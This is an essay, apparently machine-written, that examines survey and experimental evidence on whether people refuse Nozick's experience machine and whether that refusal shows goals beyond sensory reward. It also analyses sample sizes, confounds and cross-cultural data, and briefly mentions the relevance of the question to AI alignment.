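# Do People Stably and Widely Prefer Reality to an Experience Machine? Testing for Goals Beyond Sensory Reward

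## What the experience machine is meant to show, and what would count as evidence

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like, and they cannot tell it from reality while inside. The American philosopher Robert Nozick invented it in the 1970s to ask whether anything matters to people apart from how their lives feel. Most people who hear the description say they would not spend their lives in the machine. Philosophers have mainly used that refusal to argue against the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. It also bears on the psychological question examined here, which is whether human beings reliably come to want things in the world itself, and not only the experiences those things bring.

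### Nozick's two descriptions

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, she would not know she was there. Nozick also tried to rule out some easy reasons for declining. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. He asked readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines, and suggested that a few moments of distress on the way in should not outweigh a lifetime of bliss.

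He expected people to refuse anyway, and suggested three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty. And the machine confines them to a world made by other people. Nozick then imagined two more machines to meet these objections. A "transformation machine" would first turn users into the sort of people they wanted to be, and a "result machine" would bring about any results they would have produced in the world. He thought people would still find something missing. Perhaps, he wrote, they want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which means living among real things and people and actually doing what they seem to be doing.

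Nozick described the machine again in *The Examined Life* (1989). Both versions ask about a whole lifetime, but in the 1974 version the user comes out every two years and learns the truth, while the 1989 version has no scheduled exits. Some people dislike the exits themselves. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the 1974 scenario to students, 9% of those who refused said something to the effect that coming out every two years would be depressing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*. That objection has little to do with reality. In the 1989 version the user also forgets having chosen to enter, so no later realisation can spoil the pleasure. Other people remain free to enter. The suppliers are now friendly and trustworthy aliens, which should ease some worries about who is in charge. Nozick also ruled out comparisons with lives of torture,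 since almost anyone might prefer a machine to that.

The later text also has an example with no machine, so dislike of the technology cannot explain the reaction to it. Nozick wrote that few parents would wish for their children a life of great satisfactions that all depended on deceptions the children would never detect: critics who praise their work and snicker behind their backs, a partner with secret affairs, sons and daughters who pretend to love them. Nozick also answered the suggestion that people want only the pleasant *feeling* of being connected to reality by noting that the machine can supply that feeling too. He also imagined a shared machine that gives everyone matching pieces of one illusion, and found it less objectionable but still objectionable, so loneliness was only part of what he disliked.

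### Two conclusions from one refusal

The ethical conclusion is that contact with reality is good for people in itself. This contradicts hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The philosopher Ben Bramble (2016), in a survey article also titled *The Experience Machine*, set out the argument in two premises. The first is that plugging in would not be best for a person. The second is that it would be best if hedonism were true. Together, the premises imply that hedonism is false.

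The psychological conclusion is that people want more than experiences. It conflicts with psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Psychological hedonists accept that people want money, fame and knowledge, but hold that people value these things instrumentally, for the pleasure they bring. On their view, only pleasure has terminal value for people, meaning that they value it for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* treats psychological hedonism as an empirical thesis about what motivates people, so surveys and experiments can count for or against it.

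Nozick drew both conclusions, and his readers disagree about which one he intended. Fred Feldman, whom Bramble quotes, read the 1974 passage as purely psychological, because Nozick writes there about what matters to us and what we would choose, and never mentions well-being. Bramble prefers the ethical reading, partly because Nozick in 1989 called the decision to plug in a question of value. But in the same text, Nozick also said the example is useful for showing that people desire some things besides experiences.

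Even if nearly everyone would refuse the machine, it would not follow that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a parallel with wealth, which most people value, though someone who does not care about it is not necessarily mistaken. The more promising version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality because it is valuable. This inference works only if rival explanations are worse, and a bias or a fear might explain the refusals just as well.

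A further difficulty is that people can want things other than their own welfare. Jennifer Hawkins (2016) gives her own case as an example in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*. She would refuse the machine because inside it she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she is fairly sure that she would want to know whether or not the knowledge was good for her. Bramble reports nearly the opposite. He finds it highly intuitive that the machine would not be best for anyone, but he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. So a person can have either the desire or the judgement about welfare without the other. Nozick himself never inferred the value of connection to reality from people's desire for it. He held that it is important whether or not they desire it, and that they desire it because it is important.

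Whether a reason for refusing the machine is a flaw in the evidence depends on which conclusion is being tested. Hawkins's wish to follow her family's lives makes her refusal unusable as evidence about well-being, because the wish does not rest on her own good. Her refusal is still very good evidence about what people want, because she wants something that no experience inside the machine could amount to. A worry that the machine will break down makes a refusal unusable as evidence for either conclusion, since someone who cared only about pleasant experiences would worry too.

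The psychological conclusion also has weaker and stronger forms. Strict psychological hedonism is a claim about every human desire, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one person with one basic desire for something other than pleasure would refute it. The claim that human beings *reliably* come to want contact with reality is much stronger, because it requires the desire to appear in most people, across a wide range of upbringings. A desire for something other than pleasure may also still be a desire for a kind of experience. Hawkins retells the story of Sigmund Freud, who in his final illness preferred to think in torment rather than take pain medication that dulled his thoughts. Clear thinking is still a state of mind, so his choice is compatible with caring only about what happens in his own mind.

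### Goals with and without a matching sensation

A non-sensory goal is a goal about how the world is, which a person does not achieve merely by experiencing the world as being that way. For example, someone who wants a faithful partner does not achieve that goal if the partner has affairs, even if the partner hides them perfectly. A sensory reward correlate is a sensation that regularly accompanies a goal and could have trained the desire for it, as sweetness accompanies ripe fruit.

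Sex has an obvious sensory reward correlate. Orgasm accompanies it often enough that simple reinforcement could teach a person to want sex, with no further concern for how the world is. The wish not to live one's whole life under a deception has no such correlate, because a perfectly deceived person and an undeceived one could have exactly the same sensations from birth to death. Nor has anyone been rewarded for staying out of an experience machine, since none exists.

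The contrast is not sharp, because sensory reward may indirectly shape even a wish not to be deceived. A child who is hurt to find that her friends have fooled her a few times may learn to dislike being deceived, and that dislike may later extend to a deception she could never uncover. A goal can also be non-sensory and still bring plenty of pleasant sensations, as the wish for real friends does. In everyday life the friends and the pleasant evenings come together, so it is hard to tell which of them a person wants. Nozick's machine supplies the pleasant evenings without the friends, so pleasure is no longer a reason to choose real friends.

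The question has also drawn interest in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. In a 2022 online discussion, participants debated whether human development shows that a learning process can reliably produce a mind that cares about the world and not just its own reward signals. One participant suggested the wish not to live in an experience machine as a promising example, because it seemed to be a common preference that sensory reward does not directly shape.

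### Six tests for a robust preference

It helps to decide what would count against the claim before looking at the evidence, so that contrary results aren't simply explained away. If a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades, defenders of psychological hedonism can reply that she must have expected a joyful afterlife, or at least half a second of pleasure at her own heroism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if every possible choice fits the theory, no observation can test it. People who believe in non-sensory goals could make the same mistake by explaining away everyone who says they would plug into the machine.

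Each test below therefore includes a result that would count as failing it. No single test is enough to show a goal beyond sensory reward. A liking for sweet food, for example, is common, strong, lasting and easy to see in what people buy, but it is still a desire for a sensation.

1. Most people report the preference. A representative sample in which half the respondents would enter the machine would fail this test. Several surveys have found majorities against entering, but a critic named Smith objected that researchers had questioned mainly philosophy and marketing students at English-speaking universities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this objection aside, on the ground that the surveys were a check on philosophers' use of intuitions and were never an attempt to learn what humans in general think. For a claim about what humans in general want, the objection stands.

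2. The preference survives when other reasons for refusing are gone. One such reason is status quo bias, a preference for an option merely because it keeps things as they are. Researchers can look for it with a reversed scenario, in which they tell people that they are already in the machine and ask whether they would leave. If people chose to stay inside about as readily as others choose to stay outside, and nothing but familiarity could account for it, the preference would fail.

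3. The preference has measurable strength. Nozick discussed a similar issue in 1989, about the order in which happiness comes. Most people, he thought, would rather have a life of rising happiness than one of falling happiness with the same total, and would give up some of the total to get it. The order therefore has a weight of its own, beyond breaking ties. Contact with reality might have such a weight, or it might only break ties. Suppose people picked the real life in an equal-pleasure comparison, where both lives contain the same amount of pleasure, and dropped it as soon as the machine offered slightly more. That would fail the test.

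4. The same person keeps the preference. It would fail if a person's answer today told researchers almost nothing about her answer in six months, or her answer to an equivalent wording. Steady totals can hide this. If 70% of people refused on each of two occasions, and each person's second answer were independent of the first, the total would not move at all, although 42% of people would have switched sides.

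5. The preference shows in choices. Saying no to an imaginary machine costs nothing. Smith also complained that survey respondents do not face a real decision, with the feelings that a real decision would stir up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this distance as a possible strength, because calm people may judge better what is valuable. That is a fair reply about ethics, and it does not help someone who wants to know what people will actually do. The preference would fail if people who refuse the machine on paper gave no weight, in real decisions with real costs, to outcomes they would never find out about.

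6. Desire for reward does not explain the preference. Matthew Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), argued that people's wish to track reality grew strong because having it tends to make them happy. Even if he is right about where the wish came from, its object could still be the world, in the way that someone who took up the piano for praise may end up caring about the music. The test is about what people want now. Many people avoid the dentist to escape a bad hour, knowing that they will pay for it later, and some refusals of the machine may be like that: the thought of agreeing to enter is unpleasant, and saying no makes it stop. If people who refused would gladly accept once a painless procedure had removed that unpleasant moment, they were avoiding a feeling, and the preference would fail.

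## Counting who refuses, and how far people agree

Most people refuse the experience machine in most surveys, but the size of the majority varies a great deal. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 description to first-year students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality, the highest of the headline figures. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter description and found that 71% preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides, Weijers (2018) reports that only 58% of 140 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, said that one should stay out.

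The largest count comes from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. *Survey Results* reports that 1,642 philosophers answered whether they would enter an experience machine. Of these, 76.86% said no or leaned that way, 13.34% said yes or leaned that way, and 9.81% gave some other answer.

| Survey | Year | Who answered | What they answered | Refused |
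|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | 2014 (online 2013) | 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students | Nozick's 1974 machine, with an exit every two years | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | 2018 | Survey participants | A short version of Nozick's machine | 71% |
| Weijers, online | 2018 | 140 people in the US with at least a high-school education | A permanent machine; what is the best thing to do for yourself? | 58% |
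| PhilPapers | 2020 | 1,642 professional philosophers | "Would you enter?", with no description | 77% |

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The respondents answered different questions about different machines. Nozick's 1974 machine returns its users to the world every two years. The machine in Weijers's online survey is permanent, and the person choosing has already tried one and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Its users escape ordinary illness and disability, live as long as they would have outside, and meet enhanced versions of their favourite people, but no real people. Weijers called this basically a clean version of Nozick's machine, but it gives people several reasons to enter that Nozick did not spell out.

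His online survey also asked what would be best for the respondent, which isn't quite the same as asking what she would do. Hawkins and Bramble, for example, could each answer the two questions differently, because what they want can differ from what they judge best for themselves. The 58% therefore reflects judgements about welfare, and the share of people who want to stay in the real world could be higher or lower.

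PhilPapers asked philosophers whether they would enter the machine but didn't describe it, so one may have had the two-year machine in mind and another the lifetime one. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers acknowledged that there are many versions and that they had left readers to fill in the details. They also wrote that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter, though "would you enter?" was Nozick's original question. Philosophers also tend to know the standard textbook answer, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this consensus may bias them, so their 77% refusal rate is weaker evidence about people in general than the sample size suggests.

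One added detail can change the result a great deal. When Weijers told a separate group of 101 people that all their family and friends had accepted machines of their own, only 32% said that one should stay out. The 58% and 32% figures each apply to one description of the scenario, so neither is the general rate at which Americans prefer reality. When a description is vague about where the family is, respondents can make their own assumptions. Careless clicking would also pull any yes-or-no result towards 50%, though Weijers used attention tests and checked how long people took.

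### How much a small sample can show

If Weijers had surveyed another 79 students from the same population, he would probably not have found exactly 66 refusals again. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. The Wilson interval suits small samples well. If a share p of n people refuse, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

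centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

If 66 of 79 students refuse, p is 0.835. The centre is 0.820 and the half-width is 0.081, so the interval runs from about 74% to 90%. The centre is slightly below the observed 84% because the method shifts estimates from small samples towards one half. Even at the bottom of the range, nearly three quarters of such students would refuse.

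The interval for the online survey's 58% of 140 runs from just under 50% to about 66%, which does not quite exclude an even split. The two surveys' intervals do not overlap, so chance in sampling probably does not explain the gap between 84% and 58%. The surveys also differ in population, year, wording and question, and the totals alone cannot show how much each difference contributed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hindriks and Douven's 71% without a sample size, so this report gives no interval for it.

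The same formula gives a range of about 75% to 79% for philosophers. That range allows only for chance, but philosophers also chose whether to respond. PhilPapers invited 7,685 of them, and 1,785 completed the survey. If 60% of the 6,043 who did not answer the question about the machine would have refused it, the refusal rate for everyone invited would be about 64%, far below that range. Nobody knows whether non-respondents differ in this way, and surveying more volunteers would not settle it.

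Among philosophers who did not answer "other", 85% refused, almost the same as the students' 84%. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the philosophers could decline to choose between yes and no and were not given a common description of the machine.

### From a majority to agreement

A majority can be large while many pairs of people still disagree. Suppose that a share p of people refuse and the rest accept. Two people picked at random both refuse with probability p², and both accept with probability (1 − p)². The chance that they give the same answer is therefore

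p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

In the right-hand form, the chance that two people agree exceeds one half by an amount that depends on the square of the majority's distance from an even split, so modest majorities add little. At 84% refusal the chance of agreement is about 0.73, and at 71% it is 0.59. At 58% it is only 0.51, compared with 0.50 if everybody tossed a coin. For two people to agree nine times in ten, about 95% would have to refuse.

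Sampling uncertainty also affects the chance that two people agree. The students' interval of 74% to 90% corresponds to a chance of roughly 0.62 to 0.82. Among philosophers, the chance is about 0.62 when "other" counts as a third answer and 0.75 among those who chose yes or no.

The calculation gives the same result whichever answer the majority chooses. When Weijers changed the scenario so that everyone's family was in machines, refusals fell to 32%, but the chance of agreement rose to 0.56 because a larger majority now chose to enter. High agreement therefore supports the claim that people prefer reality only if the majority refuses to enter.

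Agreement in answers can also differ from agreement in what people care about. Ann might enter a machine offering 40% more happiness than her present life, and Ben might enter for 30%. They place similar weight on reality, but if the machine offered 35% more, Ben would enter and Ann would refuse. If it offered 5% more, both would refuse, and so would Carla, who would enter for 10%. A count of yes and no answers therefore cannot show whether the near-even split in the online survey came from a population in which almost everyone cares about reality to a moderate degree or one in which half the people do not care about it at all.

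How large a majority is enough depends on the argument. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe one version of the case against hedonism that assumes *no one* would connect to the machine. Every survey in the table refutes that premise, because each found some people who would. A better version requires only that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. Weijers and Nicholls call this standard arbitrary but useful, and argue that it isn't met when researchers use scenarios free of confounds. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists have used results like these to deny that an intuition in favour of reality is widespread.

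The online figure doesn't support that denial, since 58% is still more than half of the sample. The psychological claim is that human beings reliably acquire a desire for contact with reality through upbringing and experience. "Reliably" would be an odd word if only 58% of people acquired that desire. It is more reasonable at 84%, provided that those people refused because they wanted contact with reality.

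### Who is more willing to enter

Weijers also looked for traits that went with refusing. In his online sample, people were less likely to say that one should stay out if they were more interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed for more of the past week, or scored higher on a scale of closed-mindedness. For each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, the odds of refusing fell by about 37%. For example, an 80% chance of refusing would fall to about 72% with one more point of interest.

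These results are tentative because Weijers tested many traits, including personality, health, politics and religion, and had not yet corrected for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 40 unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold, two will look significant by chance on average. In the second survey, where family and friends had entered machines, neither interest in virtual reality nor depression predicted the answer. Only having supportive relationships still did, and people who had them were *more* willing to enter. They may have wanted to stay in the real world because of the people in it, though the result only just reached the 5% threshold.

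If even some of these links are real, the refusal rate depends on who is surveyed and when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with chronic pain or depression might reasonably want to plug in, and that the majority for reality may one day disappear as virtual reality becomes familiar. Refusal fell from 84% among students to 58% online, but almost everything else about the surveys changed too, so the fall does not show that this shift has begun.

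### Beyond English-speaking samples

A claim about people in general needs evidence from more than one part of the world. The students in the early experiments attended English-speaking universities, and the online sample lived in the United States. The PhilPapers survey invited philosophers from many countries, but about 80% of those invited worked in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and it included the others only if they had published in English. Refusal rates for ordinary people elsewhere are hard to find.

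Weijers defends student samples with one comparison. The philosopher Basil Smith gave a reversed scenario, which starts people inside the machine, to a mixed group from two countries and got a result of 71%. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard got 59% when he gave a similar scenario to students. Weijers thought most of the difference came from Smith's greater emphasis on having to start a new life, and concluded that students are fairly representative. The comparison is weak support because De Brigard had only about 24 students for each scenario. In a group that small, a result of 59% has an interval from about 39% to 76%, which would be compatible with almost any moderate figure.

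Experimental philosophers disagree about how much to expect such answers to vary between groups. Joshua Knobe has argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable, and that an unexpected pattern of answers found in one population tends to appear in others. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied that this is misleading because the research includes many findings of demographic difference.

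Knobe and Machery also argued over some of the evidence in the comments under *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A team had repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy. Studies that changed the content of a story usually replicated, but studies that compared different kinds of people often did not. Knobe thought this pattern was typical of the wider literature. He also cited Machery's own argument that people in different cultures make similar judgements about whether someone has knowledge in Gettier cases. In these cases, someone has good grounds for a belief that turns out to be true by luck.

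Machery objected that the team had repeated only four demographic studies, and that demographic effects tend to be small, so detecting them takes large samples. He also argued that one of the apparent failures to replicate was evidence of variation, because the original study had found no difference between people and the repeat found one. Knobe replied that this difference involved a personality trait and was not demographic in the usual sense. He accepted that four studies could not support a strong conclusion.

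The argument then turned to whether the repeats could have detected a real effect. Jonathan Phillips, another philosopher in the exchange, pointed out that one repeat had more than a 95% chance of finding an effect as large as the original. Machery answered that published effects are often inflated, and that with 422 participants the chance of finding a small effect was about 50%. Phillips calculated that chance as 83%, but Machery pointed out that Phillips had entered the total number of participants as the number in each of two groups. Phillips accepted the correction and conceded that the repeat could have missed a real effect half the size of the original.

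The experience machine surveys have the same weakness. Weijers found no significant difference between philosophy and marketing students, but only 79 people answered Nozick's version. A comparison that small would usually miss a gap of ten percentage points. A researcher would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 84% and 71%. The result is therefore weak evidence that philosophers and marketers agree, and even weaker evidence that people in different countries do.

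Even if Knobe is right that responses to changes in a story are stable across populations, refusal rates could still differ between those populations. Moving everyone's family into machines should reduce refusals in Nigeria or Peru as it did in the United States, but the rate before the change could be 84% in one country and 40% in another. Knobe also asked in the exchange whether a very small demographic difference would matter philosophically. For the claim that most people prefer reality, a gap between 84% and 79% would hardly matter, but a country where only 40% refused would be a serious counterexample.

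Translating a survey could also create differences that have nothing to do with culture. Machery and colleagues described a case in which the man widely credited with Gödel's mathematical discovery had actually stolen it, and asked people whom a speaker refers to by the name "Gödel". In the Daily Nous exchange, one commenter reported that some people read the question from the speaker's point of view and others from the narrator's. Small clarifications notably changed Americans' answers, and a Lithuanian translation of the original gave a very different split. Anyone comparing refusals of the machine across languages would have to check that people understand words such as "real", "best for you" and "should" the same way in each language.

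### What surveys of values add

Large surveys of values cover far more countries, though none includes a question about the machine. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared how people rank ten broad kinds of value. Average rankings were very similar across 13 countries with representative or nearly representative samples, and the pattern appeared again among teachers in 56 countries and students in 54. Benevolence (caring for people close to one), self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked near the top, power, tradition and stimulation ranked near the bottom, and hedonism (seeking pleasure for oneself) fell in between.

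People in many cultures therefore *say* that several things matter more to them than their own pleasure, as we would expect if goals beyond sensory reward were common. But a person who ranks benevolence first might want her friends to do well, or might want the experience of being a good friend, and she never has to choose between them on a questionnaire about guiding principles. Average rankings can also hide disagreement, because two countries can have identical averages even when the people within each differ widely.

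Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) examined that second kind of variation in the Global Preferences Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism, and the tendencies to return favours and to punish unfair treatment. These preferences varied substantially between countries, and even more between people in the same country. The altruism questions come closest to measuring whether people want external outcomes. Participants reported how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate.

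If wanting contact with reality varies as altruism does, one country's refusal rate could be a fair guide to another's but a poor guide to what any particular person wants. This is only an analogy. Donations usually help people the donor will never meet, so willingness to give suggests some concern for how the world is, but donors can also enjoy the thought of helping. Falk and colleagues did not ask whether people would give as much if the money helped no one but giving it felt just as good.

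## Removing the other reasons for refusing

A person can refuse the experience machine without caring about reality. She may be attached to her current life, love people she would leave behind, feel obliged to look after them, or doubt that the machine works. Researchers have tested these reasons by rewriting Nozick's story so that one of them no longer counts against entering, and measuring how far refusals fall. This is hard to do well because a change that removes one reason often introduces another.

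### Attachment to one's present life

People tend to keep what they already have, even when they got it by chance. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling in a survey. They could then swap it for the other item for free, but only about 10% did. If the students had followed their tastes, about half would have swapped, because the random draw would have given half of them the item they liked less. Electricity customers showed the same tendency. Some had a reliable, expensive supply and others a cheaper one that failed more often. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability, and about 60% of each group preferred the one they already had. Only 6% wanted the other group's.

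Nozick's question assumes that the reader's current life is real, so a preference for the status quo could lead even people who cared nothing for reality to refuse the machine. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the scenario so that people start inside the machine. Someone who wants contact with reality should be as keen to leave the machine as she was to stay out of it. Kolber only speculated about how people would answer. According to *Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he and Joshua Greene independently guessed that most people would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it.

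In a study published in 2010, De Brigard gave American undergraduates reversed scenarios. In his story, a visitor tells the reader that they have spent their whole life in a machine. Even dull episodes, such as queuing for concert tickets, were preparation for a greater pleasure. The operators have now realised that they connected the wrong person. The reader can return to their real life, or stay and have their memory of the conversation erased. Part of the wording appears in a blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022).

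About 24 students answered each version. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to return when the version did not describe their life outside, 13% when they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The table compares the share who stayed in each version with the result expected from each of three simple motives.

| Life outside | Someone who wants only pleasure | Someone who wants only reality | Someone who wants only the familiar | Students who stayed |
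|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Stays | Leaves | Stays | 87% |
| Monaco | Leaves | Leaves | Stays | 50% |
| Not described | No clear preference | Leaves | Stays | 46% |

None of the three motives fits all the results. The Monaco case is the hardest for anyone who thinks that people want contact with reality above all, because half the students stayed even though reality and pleasure both favoured leaving. De Brigard suggested that people value the life they have been living, whether or not it is virtual. But this doesn't explain why more than half the students gave up everything familiar when nobody had promised them a better life outside. Some may have been curious, and others may have assumed that the real life would be much like the one they knew.

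De Brigard addressed that assumption in another version, which told students that their life outside was not at all like the one they had experienced. In this version, 59% chose to stay, compared with 46% before. His explanation predicts this increase, but with about 24 students in each group, the difference is roughly three students and could easily be due to chance.

The prison figure has had more influence than it deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 84% of Weijers's students who refused Nozick's machine with the 13% who left De Brigard's, and treats the gap as evidence of status quo bias. But that 13% is only three of 24 students, and the others had an obvious reason to stay, since leaving meant prison. The version that didn't describe the life outside is a fairer comparison. In that version 54% left, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 72%, just below the 74%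 to 90% interval for Weijers's students. So the gap is probably real, but it is about 30 percentage points, not 71. The two surveys also had different researchers and different students, and *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* warns that nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains.

Rowland (2017) raises a more basic problem in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Reversing the story moves attachment to the familiar to the machine's side instead of removing it. If this attachment affected answers equally in both stories and nothing else differed, the share who prefer reality would be about 69%, the midpoint of 84% and 54%. Other things do differ, so 69% is not an estimate of that share. The calculation only shows that a majority could prefer reality despite a large shift between the two stories.

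The test for status quo bias therefore does not rule out a preference for reality. When the life outside was undescribed or unfamiliar, 46% to 59% of people chose to stay in the machine, well below the 84% who refused to enter it. Staying was as common as refusing only when the life outside was in prison, and familiarity is far from the only explanation for that choice.

### The people one would lose

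Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's groups were too small and that De Brigard had reported too little about how he ran the experiment. Smith's main objection was that the stories treat relationships unequally. Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she has ever known, including her parents and children. This makes the Monaco result look less strange, since money and artistic success may not make up for losing a family.

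Smith tested the idea with two reversed stories in which experiences were equally good inside and outside the machine. In the first, where 71% stayed, people who left had to start again with new relationships in a new place. In the second, the operators would recreate the same people and surroundings in reality, so life would go on exactly as before. Smith concluded that people who stay are sensibly holding on to things they value, and are not biased.

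Weijers agreed that the treatment of relationships may have made status quo bias look considerably larger than it was, though he thought some bias would remain. He also saw a weakness in the version where the operators recreate everything. People give up nothing by choosing reality in that version, so someone with only the faintest preference for it has a reason to choose it, and researchers can learn almost nothing from her choice about how much she cares.

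Weijers's own test was the pair of online surveys from 2018, in which moving everyone's family and friends into machines raised the share who would enter from 42% to 68%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. Weijers summed this up by saying that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the share who would stay out, which fell from 58% to 32%, does not measure how much each person values reality. A small loss of value could change many answers if many people were close to undecided.

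The added sentences did more than remove relationships. Readers learned that they would never again have contact with these people, in reality or in a machine, but that a machine would give them the experience of contact with enhanced versions. This would also make the machine more attractive to a person who cared only about pleasure, because life outside had become lonely. Readers also learned that everyone they trusted had judged the machine worth entering. Someone who wanted her real sister could not have her under either option, so choosing the simulated sister doesn't show that she would have been content with a simulation if the real one were available.

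In the first online sample, people who scored higher on a general scale of flourishing were more likely to say that one should stay out of the machine. But when Weijers used the scale's eight statements as separate predictors, only the one about supportive relationships was significant at the 5% level, and people who agreed with it more strongly were more likely to say that one should enter. The second sample showed the same association. This is puzzling if people refuse the machine because they are attached to real people. People with good relationships may look forward to enhanced versions of them, or they may worry less about losing people in general.

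Chance is another possible explanation because Weijers tested so many traits, though finding the same result in the second sample makes it less likely. The number of traits tested also makes the links with depression and closed-mindedness tentative. Each extra point on the closed-mindedness scale went with about 38% lower odds of refusing, and each extra point for depression with about 42% lower odds. "Closed-mindedness" includes disliking questions that have many possible answers, which might make a person impatient with thought experiments.

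*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) considers whether people need their relationships to continue in reality or only in their experience. Weijers proposed a case in which every other human being has gone, and one can either stay in familiar, real surroundings or enter a machine that simulates one's old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. He expected people to choose the simulated relationships, and concluded that reality matters less than other people do. He gave no survey results for this thought experiment. The case also removes much of what contact with reality was supposed to consist of, because no one is left to know or help. Many people who want to live among real people could therefore enter the machine without giving up that preference.

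### Duties to others

Some students told Weijers that they couldn't enter because they had responsibilities to others. Nozick had tried to prevent this answer by saying that other people could plug in too. Weijers thinks this made the problem worse, since a reader might refuse because she does not want to push her whole family into such a decision. In his own versions, he tells people to ignore effects on family, friends, dependents and society, and asks what is best for the person choosing.

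People may not be able to follow that instruction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to jurors who have to set aside their moral judgement of an attacker because he was mentally incapacitated. Both online surveys included the instruction, yet moving the families into machines still changed the result by 26 points, which gives some reason for the same doubt. Loneliness may explain much of that change, but some respondents may also have felt free to plug in once nobody needed them.

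Even someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could refuse on moral grounds. If she stayed out and persuaded two other people to enter, she would produce more happiness than by entering alone. Her refusal would not be evidence against hedonism about well-being, so philosophers who study well-being want to exclude such answers.

Such answers still count for the psychological question, as does Hawkins's wish to follow her family's lives. A mother who refuses because her children need her would not get what she wants by merely feeling that they were well. She would feel no guilt inside the machine, so refusing spares her at most a bad moment while she decides. Her refusal is weaker evidence that she wants contact with reality for herself, since she might enter happily once her children had grown up. Researchers should therefore record duty as a separate reason and not treat it as a mistake.

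### Distrust of the machine

Imaginative resistance is a failure to accept what a scenario stipulates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found it in 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine. Typical examples are worrying that the machine will break down or won't deliver the promised bliss. The machine would also supply the feeling of surprise, so Weijers counted people who thought life inside would be predictable.

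Of the 79 students, 66 refused, and about 22 of those (34%) gave these answers. If we exclude them, 44 of the remaining 57 students refused (77%). If all 22 would instead have entered had they accepted the story, refusals fall to 44 of 79 (56%). So distrust alone would not reverse the majority, though it could shrink it a great deal. Both calculations take the students' stated reasons at face value, but Weijers warned that the real cause of a judgement may be unconscious and that people may invent a justification afterwards.

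He attributed another 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, where people add frightening features that aren't in the story. Some of these students said the machine seemed scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that being unnatural isn't an invented feature, since the artificiality of life in the machine was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. A student who writes "it's unnatural" might be afraid of electrodes, or might be expressing a preference for reality in the first words that came to mind. A researcher can't tell which from that one line, but could find out by asking a follow-up question.

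Professional philosophers also resist the story's stipulations, and Löhr's 2018 survey suggests they do so about as often as other people. Bramble argued that artificial intelligence was too primitive to provide the pleasures of friendship, although Nozick stipulated that the machine could. Bramble also worried that the machine might replace the user's consciousness with a different one, which would mean that the user had died. Christopher Belshaw made a related point about memory. An ordinary person who suddenly found herself racing up mountains and writing like Proust would think it odd, so the machine would have to alter her mind extensively to maintain the illusion. If a person refuses because she expects to die or become someone else, her refusal doesn't show that she wants contact with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that readers should assume the user survives,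 but Nozick never said so outright, and his remark that plugging in is a kind of suicide probably made that harder to assume.

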